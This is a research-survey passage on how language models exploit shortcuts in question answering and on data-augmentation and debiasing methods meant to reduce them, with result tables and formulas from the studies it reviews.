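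Bandel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of larger models comes from pre-training. Compared with smaller versions, large BERT and RoBERTa models were 15–33% better at predicting improbable sentences but only 4–8% better at probable ones. Being better at improbable sentences might help them learn from the rare examples that a shortcut gets wrong, but the comparison doesn't test that directly. Some evidence suggests that broader pre-training also helps models of the same size. RoBERTa, which had more pre-training than BERT, did better on questions that none of the shortcuts could solve.

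Parmar and colleagues found that the larger T5 model had a similar advantage when trained only on questions with the common patterns. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, performance on other questions dropped by an average of about 8.6 points for T5-base and 4.4 for T5-large.

The effect of size is less consistent for other cues. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the position of the correct option, but in their results for the Qwen3 family, sensitivity doesn't fall steadily with size. When the models answered directly, without solved examples, moving the correct option changed accuracy by 6.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 12.1 points for the 235-billion-parameter model.

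*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked language models which of two entities had the larger value for some attribute, without giving them a passage. Larger models relied more on what they had learned about the values, and the order of the entities often influenced them less. But order remained the strongest shortcut at every size, and even the largest models tended to favour the more famous entity.

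A larger model can also exploit cues that a smaller one can't read. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) measured how features of stored notes affected models' reliance on outdated information. The effect of a note's apparent recency was 0.30 greater in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a 0.6-billion-parameter one, while the effect of its position was 0.33 smaller. The larger models were better at reading the dates and also relied more on the outdated note. When a label identified the current information, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped relying on the outdated note altogether.

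## Does changing the training data remove shortcuts?

If models rely on a shortcut because it rarely fails in training, adding examples where it does fail should make them rely on it less. Researchers have added misleading sentences, questions that people wrote to defeat a model, unanswerable questions, and labels that mark the evidence. These additions usually raise scores on tests that resemble the new training data. Gains on other tests are smaller and less reliable, partly because the added examples often contain patterns of their own that a model can learn instead.

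### Training on misleading sentences

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages containing the kind of sentence that their AddSent test adds. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences their program generated. They trained one model on the original data plus these altered examples, and a second on the original data alone.

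They then tested both models on a variant called AddSentMod, which puts the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end. It also uses different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Original training data | With altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

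The retrained BiDAF gained 36 points on AddSent but only 5 on AddSentMod. A model that had learned to recognise when a sentence doesn't answer the question would do about equally well on both. Jia and Liang infer that BiDAF had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to make both tricks useless. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the misleading sentence at a random place in the passage. It takes the false answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer, so a model can't recognize the sentence by learning a small set of names. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples were altered.

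| Training data | SQuAD | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random place | At start, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Changing the position of the added sentence lowered scores more than changing the false answers. A model trained with the sentence always at the start scored 79.81 when it was at the start in the test and 60.22 when it was at the end. A model trained with varied positions but a fixed list of false answers lost less than 4 points when the false answers changed.

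Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra signals for each word, showing whether a synonym or an antonym of it appeared in the other text. AddSent often swaps a word for its antonym, and the model's word representations do not capture antonyms well. With ordinary training, the signals raised the AddSent score by only 2 points, to 44.60, probably because few SQuAD questions require them. With training on AddSentDiverse, the signals raised the AddSent score to 78.91 and almost restored the original SQuAD score.

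These results show that varied examples can prevent a model from learning where the misleading sentence will be. They leave open whether the model would reject other kinds of misleading text, because the misleading sentences in all four altered tests are built in much the same way.

### Learning from a few examples

Retraining can also help to explain why a model failed a challenge set in the first place. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, continue its training on a small number of challenge examples, and test it on both datasets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

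| Challenge score | Original score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original score | Unchanged | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Stays low | Unchanged | The model can't easily learn what the challenge set requires |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains cues that the other lacks |

Their clearest cases come from natural language inference. One challenge set adds the phrase "and true is true" to every hypothesis. After training on 100 such examples, the model ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost, without lowering its original score. Training on examples from another challenge set, which contains misspelt words, made little difference to accuracy on that set.

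Training on 400 examples from Adversarial SQuAD let BiDAF recover more than 60% of its lost F1, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF probably relied on the added sentence always coming last. In their survey, Ho and colleagues take the quick recovery as a clear sign that a little adversarial data can reduce bias, but it could equally mean that BiDAF had replaced one shortcut with another.

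Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost less than a point on ordinary SQuAD, probably because its training data still included the original examples. Liu and colleagues continued training BiDAF on challenge examples alone, so at that stage it could ignore the last sentence without being penalised.

A quick recovery doesn't prove that a model has learned the skill a challenge set tests, either. ESIM recovered completely on a challenge set about numbers after 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on this set. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral".

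*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa trained on up to 300 altered examples of inference from tables. The model improved on examples whose tables contradicted the original facts but did worse on the original test sets.

### Changing word representations instead of text

Training can also slightly shift the numbers that represent the words, in a direction that increases the model's error, while the model learns to answer correctly despite the shift. Because the text itself doesn't change, this is one way to avoid teaching the model the features of a particular attack.

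*Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that this raised RoBERTa-base's F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5%, and that a version designed for reading comprehension added about 1% more. The model had seen no misleading sentences in training, so it can't have learned where they would appear. But the gain is small compared with AddSentDiverse's 34 points on AddSent, and it may not be dependable. An earlier study of the technique, *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), found better scores on ordinary data but concluded that it was not designed to defend against misleading sentences.

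### Questions written by people and by models

The AdversarialQA questions, which crowdworkers wrote to defeat BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, are more varied than AddSent's sentences but expensive to collect. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, therefore used them to train a model that writes more:

1. One model picks out parts of a Wikipedia passage that could be answers.
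2. A second model, trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions, writes a question for each of these answers.
3. Six question-answering models try the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If at least two agree on a different answer, that becomes the new reference answer. If none agree, the question goes.

They trained RoBERTa-large first on the generated questions, then on the human-written ones. To test whether this made the model harder to fool, they had crowdworkers ask a randomly assigned model new questions and paid a bonus for each valid question it got wrong. The last column gives each model's error rate on these questions.

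| Training data | F1, questions written against RoBERTa | Average F1, SQuAD and five other datasets | Error rate, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 60.9 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 64.2 | 17.6% |
| Also 314,811 generated questions | 58.0 | 66.3 | 8.8% |
| Also 1.5 million more, on other passages | 57.8 | 66.9 | 12.3% |

Training on AdversarialQA doubled the model's score on questions from the same collection, but people could still write questions it got wrong almost as often as before. Much of the improvement may therefore have been specific to that collection. Training on the generated questions raised the score by only 5 points but halved the error rate on new questions.

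Adding more generated questions did not always help. The extra 1.5 million questions raised F1 on SearchQA from 29.5 to 34.3 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 70.2 to 65.5, and people found the resulting model easier to defeat.

The kind of training question also affected scores. Bartolo and colleagues trained models only on generated questions, using the same number for each model. On the questions written against RoBERTa, the model scored 33.3 when the question generator had been trained on AdversarialQA and 22.3 when the generator had been trained on SQuAD. None of these experiments shows which shortcuts became weaker, and some of the gain may come from better reading in general.

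### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the original SQuAD is guaranteed to have an answer in its passage. A model can therefore pick the text that seems most related to the question without checking whether it is an answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) consider this guarantee one of the root causes of SQuAD's shortcuts. To make SQuAD 2.0, they had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not.

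One passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, but does not name the treaty. The question asks for the treaty's name. The name of the act is the right type of answer, so a model that relies on answer type is likely to choose it. About half of the wrong answers that models gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the false answers that the crowdworkers had in mind.

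Models recognised unanswerable questions much more easily when a program had made them, by swapping names, numbers and antonyms, than when people had written them. The best model of the time had an F1 of 89.6 on a test with the program's questions and 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, which used human-written ones, after training on the matching kind each time. The human-written questions were more varied, so a model could not recognise them by learning a few typical edits. They were also less reliably unanswerable, as 7% of a sample had an answer.

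In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training also protects a model against misleading sentences. They trained three models on either SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0, then added sentences like those in AddOneSent to passages with answerable questions. Each cell gives F1 before and after the sentences were added.

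| Model | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

When Tran and colleagues removed the option to reply "no answer", all three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did 5 to 7 points better on the altered passages than their SQuAD-trained counterparts. With that option, training on SQuAD 2.0 had seemed to make the models worse, but many of their errors were false "no answer" replies. RoBERTa switched from a correct answer to "no answer" on 20.5% of the questions.

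The comparison is fair, since a model trained on SQuAD always has to answer too. But outside a test like this one, nobody can tell the model in advance which questions have an answer, so the gain is hard to use. When the models again had to answer every question, the benefit carried over to four of five other datasets, but on HotpotQA the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 still scored lower on the altered passages.

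Tran and colleagues then designed an attack for models that can answer "no answer". It rewrites the question as a statement containing the word "not" and adds this statement to the passage. In one example, the question is what choice is typically left independent, and the answer in the passage is the choice of encoding. The attack adds that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The added statements do not change the correct answers, but F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38–45% of the questions, the models changed a correct answer to "no answer".

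Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and decide from that sentence alone whether there is an answer. If so, training on SQuAD 2.0 taught the models to examine that sentence more critically, but they still chose it by shared wording.

### Training a model to be unsure

Trivedi and colleagues had trained models to recognise when a HotpotQA text lacks a supporting fact. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a model to have little confidence in its answer when evidence is missing. They used no human labels for the evidence.

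They made examples with missing evidence by keeping the sentence that contains the answer and deleting or replacing other supporting text. To make examples with enough evidence, they used a program to find sentences that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer when added and lowered it when deleted. On the training set, the program found 87% of the sentences that people had marked as supporting facts, but only 61% of its choices were correct.

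Simply penalising confidence when evidence is missing can also make a model less confident when the evidence is there. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second predictor, which learns to answer without the evidence. For these examples, training minimises

loss = CE(P̂, answer) − λ × KL(P̂ ‖ P)

Here P̂ is the second predictor's distribution over possible answers and P is the main predictor's. The first term (cross-entropy) is small when the second predictor gives the correct answer. The second term measures how much the two distributions differ, and subtracting it rewards the main predictor for differing from the second. The constant λ sets the strength of this reward.

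The table shows F1 on HotpotQA and on a challenge set of 1,653 questions. The challenge set consists of the questions on which a baseline model scored zero when it read one paragraph at a time, so that model's score on the set is zero by design.

| Model | Input | HotpotQA | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One paragraph | 68.65 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | Two paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| New model, without the evidence examples | Selected sentences | 66.42 | 40.75 |
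| New model, complete | Selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |

The complete model beat the baseline by 14.5 points on the challenge set, but removing the evidence examples lowered its score by less than 4 points. The simple penalty on confidence would have made up about half of that loss.

Single-paragraph tests give more direct evidence of a change. The new model's F1 fell to 32.61 on these tests, while the baseline reached 68.65, so the new model was much less able, or less likely, to answer without all the evidence. Some of this difference may be because the baseline was trained on single paragraphs.

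### Teaching a model which text to use

A model can also be shown which sentences support the answer. If it learns to use only those, it should ignore a misleading sentence. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests this with two-stage models. The first stage selects sentences from the passage, and the second answers using only those. The first stage can be trained with the answers alone or with labels that mark the evidence. One of the datasets, MultiRC, contains questions that require several sentences to answer.

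| Model | SQuAD (F1), original → altered | MultiRC (accuracy), original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 87.2 → 59.1 | 70.7 → 63.0 |
| Reads everything, evidence labels | 87.0 → 57.3 | 71.5 → 64.0 |
| Selects sentences | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Selects sentences, evidence labels | 86.5 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.7 |

The model that selected sentences without evidence labels had smaller drops on altered passages than the model that read everything, but mainly because its ordinary scores were lower. On SQuAD, it scored worse than that model on the altered passages. Evidence labels improved the selecting model's ordinary scores but hardly affected its scores on altered passages. The labels made it better at finding the real evidence but also more likely to select the misleading sentence, which it selected 58.7% of the time on MultiRC with labels and 35.8% without.

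The position of the misleading sentence again mattered. On SQuAD, placing it at the end of the passage lowered the F1 of the selecting model without labels from 77.1 to 72.1, while placing it at the start lowered the F1 to 40.9.

Chen and colleagues had more success when they inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the model not to select them. For the selecting model with labels, accuracy on altered passages rose from 63.7% to 65.7% on MultiRC and from 81.4% to 86.1% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The random sentences did not resemble the question, so the model can't have learned the typical wording of the attack from them. It may have learned to detect sentences that don't fit the passage, which would not help with misleading text that fits.

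A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the text a model selects to support it is still sound. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found that an attack could change the selected text without changing the answer. Adversarial training, tested on MultiRC and a set of film reviews, did not make the selection significantly more robust.

For multi-hop questions, a model can also learn to produce the facts that link the question to the answer. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to give the answer, mark the supporting sentences and identify the relations between entities. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised F1 from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.4 on a small part of HotpotQA.

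In both datasets, the supporting fact is often the first sentence of its paragraph. To test whether the model relied on this, Ho and colleagues added one or two harmless sentences to each paragraph, such as a remark that a film is nice. In one comparison, these additions lowered exact match by 8.9% with the extra training and by 13.4% without it. According to the later survey, the training reduced position bias on 2WikiMultiHopQA but not on the HotpotQA subset. The survey attributes this to differences in the strength of the bias and the mix of question types. The subset also had only 3,671 training questions, while 2WikiMultiHopQA had 167,454.

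The extra training did not help with sub-questions or with questions that reverse a comparison. A model can therefore learn to produce the intermediate facts and still be unable to use them when the question changes.

### Current language models

The models in these experiments belong to BERT's generation or an earlier one, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current language models. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on questions with two to four steps. Accuracy depended on the position of the least visible piece of evidence, mainly because the models failed to recognise that evidence, and less because they could not combine the facts. This suggests that additional training for newer models should aim mainly at recognising evidence.

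The study recommends training models both to reason and to recognise evidence among irrelevant search results. Models that reason at length before answering overcame the effect of position without this training, but produced about six times as much text.

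## Does changing the training objective remove shortcuts?

Researchers can change how much a model learns from its existing training examples instead of adding new ones. They can give less weight to questions that a shortcut can solve, or stop rewarding the model for answering them confidently. Such methods have raised scores on tests where a known shortcut fails, but they usually lower scores somewhat on ordinary questions. When Mikula and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcuts directly, it did not always fall.

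### Training against a bias model

Most of these methods need a bias model, which is built to rely on shortcuts. A bias model for answer type, for example, might see the passage but only the question word. Training has three stages:

1. Train the bias model, then freeze it.
2. Train the main model on complete examples, using the bias model's predictions to change the loss.
3. Discard the bias model and test the main model alone.

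Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, compared several versions of the second stage. The simplest is product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If p is the main model's distribution over the possible answers and b is the bias model's, the combined distribution is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The softmax makes the results add up to 1, so each answer's combined probability is proportional to p × b. In span extraction, the possible answers are positions in the passage, and Clark and colleagues combine the models separately for the start and end of the answer.

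Suppose a question has two possible answers and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct answer's score has size 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In product of experts, its size is 1 minus the probability that the main model and the bias model together give the correct answer. Because the main model is evenly split, this combined probability equals the bias model's, so the gradient shrinks to 0.1 if the bias model gives the correct answer 0.9 and grows to 0.9 if the bias model gives it 0.1.

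Example reweighting is more direct. It multiplies the loss on each question by 1 − b_c, where b_c is the bias model's probability for the correct answer:

loss = −(1 − b_c) × log p_c

The table shows the size of the push under each method.

| Main model's probability for the correct answer | Bias model's probability for it | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
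| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The two methods differ most in the last row, because reweighting can only weaken the push, while product of experts can strengthen it. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from others' mistakes* that, with product of experts, the main model keeps learning from a question that misleads the bias model even after the main model starts answering it correctly.

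Both methods reduce what a model can learn from questions that a shortcut solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation to avoid this loss. They first train a teacher, which is an ordinary copy of the main model, and then soften its predictions where the bias model does well. If t is the teacher's distribution, the new target for answer j is

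s_j = t_j^(1 − b_c) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_c)

The main model learns to reproduce these targets. If the teacher assigns two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the bias model gives the correct one 0.9, the exponent is 0.1 and the targets become about 0.55 and 0.45. If the bias model gives the correct answer only 0.1, the targets stay close to the teacher's, at 0.88 and 0.12. The main model therefore still learns which answer is better, but it learns to be less confident when a shortcut would have been enough to find it.

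Utama and colleagues tested this method on natural language inference, fact-checking and paraphrase detection, but not on reading comprehension. It raised BERT's accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS, a challenge set of inference examples in which both sentences use the same words. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 84.3%.

### Learning when to use the bias model

Product of experts is mathematically justified only if the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent given the correct answer. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not by adding two codes to each inference hypothesis. The first code, at the start, usually revealed the label, and the second, at the end, showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model saw only the first code.

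The main model learned to use the second code to predict when the bias model would be wrong, and then to cancel out the bias model's contribution. When the first code was random, an unbiased model would have given an average probability of 33% to the label that code indicated. The model trained with product of experts gave it 22.5%, so it had learned to avoid that label.

Clark and colleagues' second method, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide how much weight to give the bias model on each example:

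p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b), where g(x) = log(1 + e^(w·h))

Here h is the main model's internal representation of the example x, and the weights w are learned in training. The method is the same as product of experts when g(x) is 1, and the bias model has no effect when g(x) is 0. In the test with two codes, g(x) was almost zero when the first code was unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Accuracy on examples with random codes was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with product of experts and 75.8% with Learned-Mixin. Training on random codes from the start gave 78.9%.

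However, the main model can also set g(x) close to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, a variant called Learned-Mixin +H adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × H(softmax(g(x) × log b))

H is the entropy. When g(x) is zero, the distribution is uniform and its entropy is highest, so ignoring the bias model incurs the largest penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

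Reweighting failed on a different planted code, which almost always corresponded to a wrong label and so left only two of the three labels likely. The bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, which made the weights almost equal. Reweighting reached 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for product of experts.

### Results on misleading sentences

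For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues built a bias model that scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. They trained the main model, an improved BiDAF, without any misleading sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
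| Product of experts | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned-Mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

Learned-Mixin +H gained 9 points on AddSent but lost almost 5 on ordinary SQuAD. Without the entropy penalty (the "+H"), the weight on the bias model, g(x), averaged only 0.13, so the bias model contributed little to the combined prediction during training.

Reweighting probably had no effect because this bias model gives every word in a sentence the same score. Even if it put all its probability on the right sentence, each word in a 25-word sentence would get only 4%, and the question would keep 96% of its weight.

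The 9-point gain somewhat overstates how well the method works. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. They also made the bias model ignore pronouns and numbers because AddSent's sentences never repeat those from the question. When the bias model used all words, the gain fell to 6 points and the loss on ordinary SQuAD rose to 6 points. Product of experts needs no penalty, so its smaller gain of 2 to 5 points is better evidence of how well the approach works without access to the test.

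These gains are far smaller than the 34 points BiDAF gained on AddSent when Wang and Bansal trained it on varied misleading sentences. But those sentences closely resembled the ones in the test, while Clark and colleagues used only a general idea of how models go wrong.

They also tested answer-type bias by removing either all location questions or all person questions from TriviaQA's training data and then testing on the removed type. The bias model's only input was the named-entity type of each word in the passage. Learned-Mixin +H raised exact match from 41.2% to 47.8% on locations and from 39.7% to 44.4% on people. Scores on ordinary TriviaQA questions fell by only 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively.

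### Correcting position bias

BERT learned a position bias from a training set in which every answer was in the first sentence. To correct it, Ko and colleagues used a bias model that requires no training. The model is the share of training answers found in each sentence position, which here is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for all others. The table gives BERT's F1 on SQuAD's development set.

| Method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
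|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Randomly spaced position numbers | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| Product of experts | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Learned-Mixin | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

Learned-Mixin almost removed the bias, while product of experts hardly helped, possibly because of how Ko and colleagues set up the bias model. They used the share of training answers in each sentence, b, instead of log b, so the value was 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the others. Product of experts therefore multiplied the relative probability of a first-sentence word by only e, or about 2.7, although every training answer was in that sentence. Learned-Mixin multiplies the bias term by a learned weight, g(x), which averaged 7.42. That corresponds to a factor of about 1,700. The comparison mainly shows that the correction has to match the strength of the bias.

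Learned-Mixin did no better than shuffling the sentences of each training passage, which had brought BERT's F1 to 81.9. Ko and colleagues still prefer Learned-Mixin because a model can't learn to reason across sentences from a scrambled passage. Learned-Mixin also worked for other architectures. XLNet's F1 rose from 45.3 to 79.2 overall but fell from 87.2 to 82.1 on questions with answers in the first sentence.

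Learned-Mixin raised the F1 of models trained only on first-position answers by about 16 points on both NewsQA and Natural Questions. When Ko and colleagues used the full training sets of all three datasets, Learned-Mixin changed the scores by at most about half a point. It is therefore safe to use on a less skewed dataset, but it may not help there, since BERT trained on all of SQuAD showed no preference for the first sentence even without it.

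### Several shortcuts at once

A model that stops using one shortcut may start using another. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, therefore trained against four bias models at once. The first was given only the question word and the passage, and the second was given no question. The third was trained only on the passage sentence most similar to the question. The fourth was a simplified BiDAF meant to find any other shallow patterns. The table shows how many training questions each bias model answered correctly.

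| Dataset | Solved by at least one | Solved by all four |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 74.5% | 6.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.8% | 23.2% |
| SQuAD | 61.9% | 3.4% |
| TriviaQA | 58.1% | 6.2% |
| NewsQA | 31.8% | 1.0% |

Discounting every question that any of the four could solve would weaken most of the training data. Wu and colleagues instead give each question the weight

weight = min over k of [(1 − EM_k / EM_teacher) × β_k]

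EM_k is the exact match score of bias model k on the dataset. β_k is the probability the model gives the correct answer to this question, or zero if it answers wrongly. If a bias model scores 30 and the teacher 60, the first factor is 0.5, so a shortcut that solves much of a dataset counts for less. Because the formula takes the minimum, the weight is zero if any bias model answers wrongly. The method therefore affects only questions that all four bias models answer correctly, which is about a quarter of Natural Questions and very little of SQuAD.

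In one version, the weight replaces b_c in confidence regularisation. Wu and colleagues trained BERT this way on Natural Questions and tested it on six other datasets, including DROP and RACE. The table gives the exact-match scores.

| Training | Natural Questions | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 34.0 |
| Against shared wording only | 58.3 | 34.3 |
| Against all four, earlier method that averages the weights | 64.3 | 34.4 |
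| Against all four, Wu and colleagues' method | 65.0 | 36.4 |

Training against a single shortcut lowered the score on Natural Questions by 5 points and brought almost no benefit elsewhere. Training against all four raised both scores. The gains were smaller, a little over 1 point, when BERT was trained on five datasets together. Training on NewsQA, which permits the fewest shortcuts, showed no clear gain. The method helped least on a dataset of questions about relations between entities, where the bias models scored highest. This fits the method's rationale, since dropping a shortcut does not raise the score on a test where the shortcut works.

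It is less clear how much of the gain comes from weaker shortcuts, because learning from a teacher's probabilities alone can improve a model. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that applies the weights directly to the loss, which gained 1.7 points on the six datasets. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with the reference answers lowered this version's score by 2.0 points, more than erasing the gain. Better scores on other datasets are also only indirect evidence of weaker shortcuts, since Štefánik and colleagues showed that question-answering datasets share many shortcuts.

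The survey by Ho and colleagues lists Adversarial SQuAD as the test for Wu and colleagues' method and other datasets as the test for Learned-Mixin. These two entries seem to be swapped.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

All of these bias models require someone to know or suspect what the shortcut is. Sanh and colleagues instead used TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in their main model. They trained it on the same complete examples as the main model, assuming that a model with so little capacity would learn mostly shortcuts.

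Sanh and colleagues checked this on the inference dataset MNLI by examining the 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong. In 43% it had predicted a contradiction for a hypothesis with a negative word such as "not", and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for two sentences with many words in common. Both patterns are known shortcuts in MNLI. They then used TinyBERT in product of experts on SQuAD. The table gives the F1 scores.

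| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| TinyBERT | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| BERT, product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| BERT, product of experts and ordinary loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Product of experts alone lowered the SQuAD score by more than 5 points and barely raised the score on the altered passages. Adding back some of the ordinary training loss raised the score on the altered passages by 2 to 3 points and lowered the SQuAD score by about 2. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned something useful about SQuAD as well as shortcuts, so training against it also discouraged real reading.

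The method had a much larger effect on inference. BERT's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS examples where shared wording misleads, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on those where shared wording gives the right label. When the weak model was too strong, at 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% where shared wording misleads, but 3% where it gives the right label and 28% on ordinary MNLI. The main model had evidently learned to do the opposite of the shortcut. A high score on a challenge set where the shortcut always fails can therefore be misleading unless the model also does well where the shortcut works.

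In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) made a weak model by limiting its training instead of its size. They trained a copy of the main model for a few passes on a small sample, such as 2,000 examples, and used it as the bias model for the rest of the data. They assumed that models learn shortcuts first. To support this, they added codes to MNLI examples that usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% when the code matched the label and almost 0% when it didn't.

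With product of experts, using a briefly trained model as the bias model raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, about as much as a bias model designed for shared wording, but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. A briefly trained model can pick up several shortcuts at once, which reduces the influence of many examples on training. To limit the drop in MNLI accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually flattened the bias model's probabilities during training, so that all examples counted more equally towards the end. MNLI accuracy rose to 81.9%, but HANS accuracy fell to 66.8%. They did not test reading comprehension.

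The method could fail because some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, answer position was easier to learn on Natural Questions than shared wording or answer type. A briefly trained bias model might therefore detect answer position but miss the other two. A small model has a similar limitation if the main model can use a cue that the small one can't.

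A weak model of either kind can answer a question correctly by using a shortcut or, if the question is easy, by reading the passage. Its predictions don't show which it did, so training against it discourages both. If a shortcut almost never fails in training, even a perfect bias model leaves few examples to learn from. Product of experts also failed when Sanh and colleagues planted a code that indicated the right answer nearly all the time.

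A separate bias model also takes extra time to train. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the bias model from the shallow layers of the main model and train both together. They report better results than other methods on two of three language-understanding tasks, with high scores on ordinary test data. The method is more convenient but still assumes that shallow features are mostly shortcuts.

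### Selecting hard examples

Instead of changing the loss, researchers can change which examples a model trains on. Ho and colleagues describe several ways to choose them:

- Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) followed the loss on each example during training. The examples whose loss varied most were the most valuable, and removing easy ones could help a model generalise.
- Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2021) gave a model extra training on examples that it had often learned and then forgotten.
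- Le Bras and colleagues (2020) filtered out examples that were too easy to predict.

The survey also includes Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021), which it describes as retraining on examples with a low loss. This description seems to be backwards. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that the first model got wrong, which have a high loss. Giving more weight to low-loss examples would favour the examples that a shortcut already solves.

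All of these methods treat difficulty as a sign that a shortcut has failed. But a question can also be hard because its reference answer is wrong, and extra training on such questions would teach the model errors.

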